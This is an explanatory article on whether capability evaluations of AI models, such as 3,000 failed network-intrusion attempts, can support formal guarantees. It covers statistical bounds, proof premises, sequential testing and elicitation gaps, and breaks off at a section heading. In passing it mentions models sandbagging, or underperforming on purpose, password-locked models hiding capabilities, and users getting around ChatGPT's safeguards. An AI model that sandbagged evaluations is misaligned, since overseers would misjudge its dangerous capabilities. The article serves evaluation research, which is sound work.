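# Turning capability evaluations of AI systems into formal guarantees

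## What would it mean to turn a test result into a guarantee?

A capability evaluation tests whether, and how often, an AI system can complete a kind of task. Developers test for capabilities that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into computer networks, and use the results when deciding whether to release a model. A formal guarantee is a precisely stated property that someone has proved from explicit premises, often with a program checking every step. Whether a test result can become part of a guarantee depends on exactly what the test established, which is usually less than its score suggests.

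Suppose a developer tests a language model on a defined family of network-intrusion tasks. In each attempt, the model has a fixed set of tools and a fixed computing budget, and it faces a simulated network drawn at random from the family. The attempt succeeds if the model reads a protected file. The model fails all 3,000 independent attempts. An evaluation with no successes is called a null result, and the developer wants to turn this one into a guarantee, meaning a proved statement to the effect that the model will not break into networks.

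### What the evaluation measures

Evaluators start with a suite of tasks that stand in for the harm they care about, here simulated networks for real ones. They then choose an elicitation method, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and further training with which they try to get the model's best performance. The method also includes scaffolding, the program around a model that passes it the output of its tools and lets it work over many steps. The European Union's AI Code of Practice requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched both to the abilities of potential misusers and to the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Finally, the evaluators use a grading rule to mark each attempt as a success or a failure and report the share of successes, which is zero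 for the 3,000 attempts.

People read quite different limits into a score like that. One is a limit on what the model can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat a capability as a hidden property of a system that explains its success across tasks, as opposed to its score on one benchmark. They start from a standard model in educational testing, where the probability of success on a task is

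$$\sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's capability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, and $a > 0$ sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get harder. When capability equals difficulty, the system succeeds half the time. The success rate never reaches zero, and with $a = 1$, a system facing a task eight units above its level still succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts. Under this formula, "the model lacks the capability" means that its success rate is too low to matter, and someone has to decide how low that is.

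Another reading concerns what the model tends to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. A system's propensities can make it fail even when it has the ability to succeed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15. A reckless system chooses the $500 option and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. Similarly, a model trained to refuse hacking requests could fail 3,000 intrusion tasks that it is able to complete.

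The 3,000 attempts most directly measure a success rate rather than either of these. A success rate is the probability that one attempt succeeds, for a given model, task distribution and elicitation method. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports results for an agent that operates a computer and was run ten times on each task. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on only about 36%, so it both succeeded and failed on about 42% of them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

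A low success rate is a defect in an agent meant to book flights, but it is less reassuring than it seems when the concern is intrusions, because an attacker can retry. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 1/1{,}000$, a thousand attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success.

### What a proof checker confirms

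Consider a lift rated for 500 kg. Its designer wants to prove that the lift never moves with more than that on board. This requirement is the specification. The proof uses two premises: the controller never starts the motor with more than five people inside, and no passenger weighs more than 100 kg. If there are $n \le 5$ passengers with weights $w_i \le 100$, then $\sum w_i \le 5 \times 100 = 500$. If the designer writes the premises, specification and proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from what precedes it.

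Now four passengers of 100 kg get in with one of 130 kg. The lift carries 530 kg, and the proof is still valid. The checker confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it could not check the passengers' weights. The proof would be the same whether the designer got the 100 kg figure by weighing 3,000 people in the lobby or made it up.

*Axioms*, a chapter in the manual for the proof checker Lean, contains the extreme case. Lean does not test whether a new axiom, a premise accepted without proof, is true or even consistent with the others. A user who declares a false statement as an axiom can therefore prove that 2 = 5, and Lean will accept the proof. On request, Lean will print every axiom a proof depends on, so an auditor can at least find the premise that needs defending. The manual's guidance on validating proofs also warns that checking a proof does not establish what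 the theorem's statement means, so even a proof that passes Lean's strictest check may be for the wrong theorem.

Real proofs have the same structure, with more premises. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that keeps other programs apart. Its developers have machine-checked proofs that its code is free of whole classes of error, such as buffer overflows. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the premises, which include that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state. The developers know that another premise is false. Their proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information could escape, but the model omits timing channels. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion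 holds only for the channels in the model. The developers also concede that users of seL4 may expect behaviour that no proved property covers.

Formal proof is still useful because an explicit list of premises is far easier to examine than many thousands of lines of code, as the seL4 developers point out. But if a developer uses "this model succeeds at most once in a thousand attempts" as a premise, the proof checker does not check whether it is true, so the developer has to justify it separately.

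### Three strengths of claim

Suppose $f(x) = 1$ when the model breaks in on input $x$, and $f(x) = 0$ when it fails, where an input includes the task, the prompt and the surroundings. The notation comes from He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, who use it to mark unsafe and safe scenarios for robots and self-driving cars. The developer could make any of these claims:

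| Scope | Statement | In the intrusion case |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs tested | $f(x_i) = 0$ for $i = 1, \dots, 3{,}000$ | The model failed these 3,000 attempts |
| A stated distribution $P$ of inputs | $E_{x \sim P}[f(x)] < \tau$ | On tasks drawn from the family, the success rate is below $\tau$ |
| Every input in a set $X$ | $f(x) = 0$ for all $x \in X$ | No task, prompt or situation in $X$ leads to a break-in |

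Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, call such guarantees empirical, distributional and universal, and rank them by how many adversarial situations each covers. But a guarantee's strength depends on more than coverage. A bound on the average over $P$ extends to inputs that nobody tested, but success can still be certain on a particular input if that input is rare enough under $P$. An ordinary user will probably never encounter that input, but an attacker will look for it.

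In Moon and Varshney's ranking, no method that acts on the model itself reaches a universal guarantee. Their own universal result is about the software through which a model acts. They prove that, whatever actions the model issues, the software never carries out one that the policy forbids, as long as every outside effect passes through that software. This guarantee is attractive because it needs no claim about what the model can do, but for the same reason it doesn't help the developer who wants to use the 3,000 failures.

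*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building guarantees from a world model, a specification and a verifier, and it grades the verifier on a finer scale. The scale runs from Level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, a sound result whose proof is short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc testing is Level 1. Tests that fill in a template at random are Level 3, which is roughly where the 3,000 attempts belong. A sound bound on the probability of failure, one that the true probability cannot exceed if the assumptions hold, first appears at Level 9. The paper counts nothing below Level 8 as a strong guarantee.

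How much failure a claim allows is separate from its scope. An absolute guarantee rules out the bad event, while a probabilistic guarantee bounds its probability. A probabilistic guarantee can equally be a theorem, since the proof establishes an inequality. He and colleagues want the field to aim for probabilistic guarantees. They know of no self-driving car that anyone has shown to be free of crashes in real traffic, and they cite thresholds that other industries use, such as $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for aircraft and $10^{-4}$ per item for robots that handle objects.

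When the ceiling comes from sampled tests, there is also a chance that the sample was misleading. Suppose a report states that at most one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, by a method that errs at most 5% of the time. The 1-in-1,000 figure describes the model, while the 5% describes the method that produced that figure. The 5% is easy to leave out when someone else uses the statistician's result in a proof.

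Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same operating domain. The test supports that conclusion only loosely, since a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. They add that the inference breaks if conditions change, for instance if human drivers grow used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

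### Showing presence and showing absence

To show that the model can break into a network, the developer needs only one task and one way of using the model that works. Showing that it cannot requires every way of using it to fail on every task. If $S(e, x)$ means "the model succeeds on input $x$ under elicitation $e$", the capability exists when $\exists e\, \exists x\; S(e,x)$ and is absent when $\forall e\, \forall x\; \neg S(e,x)$. One successful test therefore proves that the capability exists, while a failed test rules out success for only one pair $(e, x)$.

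Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, base their case on the fact that a completed task gives a lower bound on what a system can do, while a failed one gives no upper bound. The lower bound holds only if the success is genuine, and not the result of a leaked answer or a broken grading rule. Their main illustration is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow cases. When Project Naptime gave the same model new scaffolding, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the original 5% was only a lower bound.

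Something similar happens with tests of safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues recount that ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, but users still found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds within the current paradigm, in which evaluators infer capability from observed behaviour. When the concern is human misuse, they say, evaluators need only consider what people could get out of the model, so the bound has to cover only the ways of using it that an attacker could find. This narrower bound may be achievable against amateurs, but is less so against a state. It also assumes that the evaluators are better at elicitation than the attackers, and it doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

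### What separates 3,000 failures from a guarantee

The developer's record covers only tested inputs, but the developer wants a guarantee about the model in use. Several things could be true of the model that would make the guarantee false even if the record is accurate.

The developer may have been lucky. A model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts would fail all 3,000 about 74% of the time. More attempts would shrink this gap but not the ones below.

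All 3,000 attempts used the same elicitation method. Better scaffolding, a larger computing budget or further training might have produced successes, as new scaffolding did for GPT-4 Turbo. The model might also have scored zero because it refused the tasks or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

A guarantee would also have to cover inputs that the tests did not contain. The test tasks came from a defined family, but real networks are not drawn from any such family. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a system which answers 60% of the questions in a standardised set will probably do about as well on further questions from that set, but they point out that real-world tasks do not come from standardised sets. An attacker also chooses the target and words the prompt, and has good reason to choose ones unlike those in the test.

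Finally, the system may change after the test. The developer may retrain the model, connect it to a new tool, or raise the limit on how long it can work. A user may paste in a network intrusion manual that supplies a step the model was missing. The 3,000 failures come from one version of the model in one configuration, so a guarantee based on them needs some reason to believe that the same system is still running.

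## How low a success rate can failed attempts establish?

Luck is the most easily quantified reason why 3,000 failures fall short of a guarantee. To isolate it, we can assume that the model and elicitation method stay fixed and that each attempt draws its task independently from the same family. The success rate is then a single unknown number $p$, and the developer wants the lowest upper bound on $p$ that the failures support.

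### The bound after a null result

One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. If the model succeeded 1% of the time, 3,000 failures in a row would have a probability of about $10^{-13}$, compared with 74% at a rate of one in 10,000. Between these two rates lies the one at which the record would turn up exactly 5% of the time, and that rate is the 95% upper bound:

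$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996, so the bound is close to $3/n$. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The approximation is always higher than the exact bound. After ten failures, it gives 30% instead of 26%. After 3,000, it gives 0.1% instead of 0.0998%, so the developer can claim that the model succeeds at most about once in 1,000 attempts.

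The claim means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, this many attempts would all fail at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%. Assigning a probability to the rate itself requires some belief about the rate before testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these two kinds of "confidence" have radically different meanings, though people base decisions on both.

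The general bound is about $-\ln\alpha / n$ for an error rate of $\alpha$, so moving from 95% to 99% confidence only raises the developer's bound from 0.10% to 0.15%. Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as many attempts. A single success among the 3,000 would have raised the 95% bound only to about 0.16%, but it would also have shown that the capability exists.

### Ten thousand attempts

Because attackers can retry, the bound has to cover many attempts. Suppose that they make 10,000 independent ones in the model's first year. If the true rate sits at the bound, the chance of at least one success is

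$$1-(1-0.000998)^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%.$$

This is a worst case and no forecast, since the true rate may be zero. The 3,000 failures are compatible with both.

Now let the developer start from the outcome it wants, which is a chance of at most 1% that any of the 10,000 attempts succeeds. That requires a per-attempt rate of about one in a million, and by the rule of three, about 3 million attempts without a success. More generally, to cover $k$ later attempts with a total risk of $\delta$, the developer needs

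$$n = k\,\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\delta)}$$

failed attempts. At $\delta = 1\%$ the ratio is 298 test failures for each attempt in use, so the 3,000 failures cover ten attempts.

The later attempts need not be independent, because the chance that at least one of $k$ events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, even if they are correlated. If each of 10,000 attempts has at most a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 1%. This does assume that each later attempt has a success rate no higher than the tested one, which is doubtful when attackers choose their own targets.

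### How far a null result should move belief

An upper bound is available after any number of failures, even ten, so it does not tell a developer whether the evaluation was worth much. Kaur approaches this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the rate of harmful outputs is unacceptable, at $p_u$. Under the other it is acceptable, at some fraction $r$ of $p_u$. The likelihood ratio of a null result is the probability of seeing it under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

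$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-r\,p_u}\right)^{n}.$$

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unacceptable by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after the test. A $\Lambda_0$ of 1 means the test was uninformative. Kaur mostly sets $r$ to one half, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction in harm.

For 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of one in 1,000, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77, which barely changes the odds. For the developer's 3,000 attempts it is 0.22, which would turn even odds into odds of about 4.5 to 1 that the rate is the acceptable one. But if the unacceptable rate is one in 10,000, the same 3,000 failures give 0.86. The same number of failed attempts is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because a record with no successes is then likely under both hypotheses.

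Setting a required ratio $\tau$ and a largest affordable number of trials $N_{\max}$ gives Kaur's boundary rate,

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

Above this rate, but not below it, some feasible test can move the odds by the required factor if every trial fails. If the odds only have to halve, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000 with 100,000 trials and about one in 2,200 with 3,000 trials. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm falls below the boundary, since the true rates are largely unmeasured.

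The factor $\tau$ comes from the cost of mistakes. If releasing an unsafe model is $L$ times as costly as delaying a safe one, and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are $O_0$, then release is justified once the likelihood ratio is at most $1/(L\,O_0)$. A regulator who starts from even odds and treats an unsafe release as 100 times costlier needs a ratio of 0.01. The number of clean trials for several standards is as follows, again with the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one:

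| Standard | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 3,000 attempts just meet the second standard at one in 1,000, which is equivalent to the 95% bound, but fall well short of the regulator's 9,204. The likelihood-ratio rows also depend on the choice of $r$. Comparing one in 1,000 with a rate of zero takes about half as many trials as comparing it with one in 2,000. A developer could pick the easier comparison after seeing the result, which is a reason to fix the hypotheses beforehand.

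Kaur also argues against people who dismiss benchmarks altogether. With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output whenever the unacceptable rate is above about 1.3 in 1,000. At a rate of 1%, it carries 1.4 times as much evidence. But at that rate the single harmful output is also evidence of safety, because the unacceptable model would have produced about five, so the comparison is less striking than it sounds. These results concern how often the model does harm. On whether it can do harm at all, Kaur agrees that one reproduced success is strong evidence and a null result is almost none.

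Kaur then compares eight existing test suites with these standards. Detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% between two models with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts per model, and the largest suite has 2,100. A comparison using AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, would detect that drop 23% of the time. Seven of the eight suites do have the 299 prompts that suffice to bound a single model's harm rate at 1%. But a model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 would produce no harmful outputs on AdvBench 59% of the time.

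This audit shows what test suites of these sizes could establish at assumed harm rates, and it doesn't measure any model's actual rate. Kaur applied the same assumed rates to every suite, so the results differ only because the suites differ in size. The suites also measure different things. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz about safety. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research lab, and argues that skilled attack campaigns can provide far more evidence per trial than fixed lists of prompts. The campaign figures behind that argument are also illustrative. However, the formulas for null results are elementary, and anyone can check them.

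### Attempts that are not independent

Evaluators rarely write 3,000 unrelated tasks. Suppose the developer instead wrote 120 network templates and generated 25 variants of each by changing names, addresses and passwords. A model that cannot find the flaw in one variant will probably miss it in the other 24, so those failures add less information than failures on unrelated tasks would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If clusters contain $m$ attempts each and the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster is $\rho$, then

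$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $m=25$ and $\rho=0.1$, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 attempts count as about 880 and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur warns that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the zero-success formula is only a rule of thumb, because the correction describes the variance of an average. A better method models each cluster as having its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For the same $m$ and $\rho$, that model gives a bound of about 0.20%. Both corrected bounds are higher than the 0.1% that the developer would have reported.

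Neither method helps unless the developer knows $\rho$, which can't be estimated from a null result because estimating a correlation requires variation in the outcomes, and here every outcome is the same. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) use two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that a program fails on one run given that it failed on the last. A record with no program failures has no runs that follow a failure, so it provides no direct evidence about the second unknown. The developer would have to estimate the correlation from other data, such as results on easier intrusion tasks where the model sometimes succeeds.

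Counting templates instead of attempts avoids $\rho$ altogether. If the 120 templates are independent draws and none produced a success, then at most 2.5% of templates would produce one in 25 attempts, at 95% confidence. The average success rate per attempt cannot be higher than that. This bound holds for any correlation within templates, but it is 25 times weaker than the original claim.

Published results often leave out what a reader would need to make such corrections. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 responses, but the four cases are a count of prompts. Users receive individual responses, and the published figures aren't enough to calculate the rate per response. Anthropic also noted that about half of the sampled responses were affected in one of the four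 cases, so outcomes varied within that prompt.

### Stopping early and starting again

The zero-success formula assumes that the developer fixed the number of attempts in advance. If the true success rate is one in 1,000, a run of 2,995 attempts has a 5% chance of producing no successes. Suppose the developer responds to each success by blaming a faulty task and starting a new run, up to a limit of ten runs. The chance of getting a run with no successes then rises to 40%. If the developer reports only that run, the stated error rate of 5% is too low.

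Sequential tests let evaluators check results as they arrive and decide when to stop, while keeping the promised error rate. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) count a capability as absent if its success rate is below a threshold $p_0$. They test this with the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after every attempt and stops when the ratio crosses a limit. When the capability is absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees.

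The 40% saving cannot apply to the developer's 2,995 attempts. It would reduce them to about 1,800, and a model with a success rate of one in 1,000 has a 17% chance of failing 1,800 times in a row. A rule that stopped there could not keep its error rate at 5%. The saving must be relative to larger fixed designs, such as those that allow an occasional success. A fixed design that allows one success needs about 4,740 attempts to establish a bound of one in 1,000. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also apply their tests to published evaluations, and find that several widely cited claims that a model lacks a capability rest on too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policies imply.

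Another approach treats testing as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the success rate is $u$ or more. Each failed attempt multiplies the stake by $1+\lambda u$, and each success multiplies it by $1+\lambda u-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and sets the size of the bet. If the hypothesis is true, the stake does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If it does reach 20, the gambler can reject the hypothesis at 95% confidence, however often anyone has looked at the results. With $u$ at one in 1,000 and the largest possible bet, this takes 2,998 straight failures, three more than a test whose length is fixed in advance. However, a single success at that bet size would wipe out nearly the whole stake.

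*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses such bets, averaged over many bet sizes, to bound the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Before any failure occurs, every kind is unseen, so this probability is the ordinary failure rate. After testers find and fix a problem, the bound covers only problems that the fix would not address. The method therefore suits developers who fix problems during testing, which the zero-success formula does not allow. In its basic form, it needs independent inputs drawn from the same distribution that the system will encounter in use. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) also lists independence as a limitation of some sequential methods, and adds that relaxing it requires more samples.

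### Testing for many capabilities at once

Suppose the developer tests for 20 dangerous capabilities and reports a 95% bound for each. If all 20 true rates lie just above their bounds and the tests are independent, each test has about a 5% chance of producing no successes. The chance of at least one false bound is then 64%, so the developer cannot say with 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold.

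The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive for this setting, divides the permitted error among the tests, so each of the 20 gets 0.25%. Because $-\ln 0.0025$ is about 6, the rule of three becomes a rule of six, and 3,000 attempts per capability without a success support a joint bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Restoring 0.1% takes about 6,000 attempts per capability. The correction works whether or not the tests are related, and it grows slowly with the number of capabilities. At 100 capabilities, the rule of three becomes a rule of 7.6.

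### Testing one step at a time

Evaluators can test the steps of an intrusion separately by dividing it into milestones, such as gaining a first foothold and then obtaining an administrator's password, and starting the model from a prepared state just before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a record of failures at every milestone implies about a whole campaign of attempts.

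If an AI system fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and its success rates on the four are equal, then each rate is at most 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. If any failure sends the attacker back to the start, a break-in needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of at most $0.088^4$, or about six in 100,000. In a campaign of 169 attempts at individual milestones, such a run could begin at 166 places, so the probability of a break-in is at most $166 \times 0.00006$, or about 1%. Forty failures are therefore enough to support a 1% bound on the whole campaign, whereas whole-task testing required 298 failures per attempt.

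If the attacker instead keeps every milestone it has passed, the same 40 failures cover only ten attempts. Many real intrusions are closer to this case, since a stolen password still works after the next step fails.

This method needs fewer attempts because it multiplies four small probabilities, which is valid only if the rates hold at every point of the campaign, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample with two milestones. Suppose 1% of campaigns have a hidden factor, such as an unpatched server, and every attempt succeeds when it is present and fails when it is absent. Tested from a fresh start, each milestone has a success rate of 1%. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching both milestones, but the true chance is 1 in 100. The calculation also assumes that the attacker cannot skip a milestone or find another route, and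 testing the milestones does not check this.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers who certify aircraft had to do the same arithmetic decades ago, for much lower rates. They use "failure" for the bad event, which here is a successful attempt, so a failure-free test corresponds to 3,000 attempts with no break-in. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the aircraft threshold of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

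Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to confirm a very low failure rate by testing. Their example is a system with a $10^{-9}$ probability of failure over a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of $10^{10}$ hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a single failure. With ten thousand copies running in parallel, the average wait would be 114 years.

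They also examined a shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because testers find the frequent bugs early and the remaining ones rarely cause failures.

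Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion through Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing will run for a further time $t$ with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

At $t=t_0$ this is one half, so an observer must have seen a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of seeing a billion more. For the 3,000 failed attempts, the formula gives a 50% chance that the next 3,000 contain a success and a 77% chance that the next 10,000 do. The 77% is lower than the worst case of 99.995%, but it doesn't support a guarantee either.

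A developer can test a thousand copies of a language model at once, whereas Butler and Finelli observed that the cost of fault-tolerant hardware, such as flight computers, rarely allowed more than ten copies on test. If an intrusion attempt takes an hour, 3 million attempts on 1,000 copies take 125 days. Butler and Finelli allowed a similar exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. Testing such a system can establish very low bounds in a feasible time. A flight control system did not qualify because it handles ten or more inputs per second in use.

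In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on the debate and accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They denied having set a numerical limit on what testing could show, though others had credited them with figures such as $10^{-4}$. They argued that each kind of evidence has a limit that depends on the system and the budget. Once testing becomes easy, the main doubt is about the equipment around the test, including the program that decides whether each run was correct. For the intrusion tests, that program is the grading rule. If it misses half of all successes at random, the true bound is twice the reported one. If it misses every success of a particular kind, such as copying the protected file without opening it, then even 3 million attempts with no recorded success give no evidence about how often that kind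 occurs.

### Can prior evidence replace trials?

All of these figures are calculated from the test record alone. A developer usually knows more, and might argue that good reasons to expect a low success rate should reduce the number of attempts needed. Conservative Bayesian inference gives such reasons limited credit. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a full probability distribution for the unknown rate, and with zero failures the answer depends heavily on the shape of that distribution. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor only for a goal $\epsilon$ for the failure rate and a confidence $\theta$, held before the test, that the system meets it. They then find, among all distributions that fit these two numbers, the one least favourable to the system. It puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\epsilon$, and the rest on a rate just above the bound $p$ that the assessor wants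 to claim.

For a failure-free test and small rates, the number of trials needed to reach a confidence of $c$ comes to approximately

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}.$$

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car causes deaths no more often than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human needs only 69 million. An assessor who is 10% confident of this needs 476 million, more than the classical calculation requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes optimistically that high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible level.

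For the intrusion tests, suppose the developer is 90% confident that the success rate is at most one in 100,000 and wants to claim one in 1,000. The formula then requires 755 failed attempts instead of 2,995. If the developer is 90% confident that the rate is at most one in 100 million and wants to claim one in a million, it requires about 755,000 instead of 3 million. Cutting the number of attempts by a factor of four is useful, but a claim of one in a million still takes hundreds of thousands of them.

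The formula also shows that the saving comes from prior evidence, which can replace trials only to the extent that someone has justified it. At $\theta = 95\%$ the logarithm is zero, and the developer needs no tests because it was already as confident as it wanted to be. No amount of testing supports a bound below $\epsilon$, since the assessor has given no reason to believe in any lower rate.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior for a self-driving car might come from a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional means. It is harder to see what could support a prior that a model is unable to break into networks. The developer could point to earlier models that turned out to be harmless. Littlewood and Strigini analyse such arguments and find that after $n$ successes in $n$ similar projects, an observer who began with no information should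 put the chance of another at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight harmless models out of eight would give the required 90%. But the formula assumes that the ninth model is similar to the other eight, and that the developer knows the earlier models' success rates were below one in 100,000. Establishing that by testing alone would have taken about 300,000 attempts on each model, all of them failures.

Evidence from use could build up gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a manufacturer deploys a few vehicles first and expands as safe operation accumulates. An AI developer without a strong prior would find this slow. At a risk of 1% per stage, 3,000 failed attempts permit ten attempts in use, and if those ten also fail, they lengthen the record by only a third of one percent.

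Earlier evidence also becomes weaker when the system is updated. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough for the claim above, and calculate how many more miles an updated version must drive. An assessor who is certain that the update is no less safe needs no more miles. One who is 99% confident needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than twice what the original car needed, because the assessor no longer has a direct reason to believe that the updated car meets the goal. If confidence in the update is 10% or lower, then in the worst case no number of miles driven by either version supports the claim. A developer who trained its new model to be more capable than the last one would struggle to argue that it is no better at breaking into networks.

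## Why does failure on a test not show that a model lacks the capability?

The 0.1% bound from the 3,000 failures applies only to the elicitation method that the developer used, and an attacker can use others. Even if the success rate with the developer's method were known to be exactly zero, another method might succeed.

### Capability as a maximum

Let $p(e)$ be the model's success rate on the intrusion tasks under elicitation method $e$, and let $E_A$ be the set of methods available to an actor $A$. The model's capability in that actor's hands is the highest success rate that any of these methods achieves:

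$$C_A = \max_{e \in E_A} p(e).$$

For any method $e_0$ in the set, $p(e_0) \le C_A$, so the success rate under one method is a lower bound on the capability. The 3,000 failures show with 95% confidence that $p(e_0)$ is at most 0.1%, but $C_A$ could still be 70%. Three million more attempts would give a more precise estimate of $p(e_0)$ but no information about the other methods. Taking the best result from ten methods would give the developer a better lower bound, but it would not give an upper bound on $C_A$.

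The set $E_A$ needs a limit, because almost any model can break into a network if the prompt contains a complete script for doing so. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. This definition covers only prompts, but someone who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can also fine-tune it. That person can therefore get a higher capability from the same model than an ordinary user can.

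Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen the most the model can do. They add that a model that barely fails at every step of an intrusion might succeed once the prompt supplies what it was missing, and that it is hard to predict when this will happen.

Even if evaluators improve a method until the score stops rising, the score can still rise steeply under a different method, as it did in Barnett and Thiergart's main example.

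### How far scores move with the method

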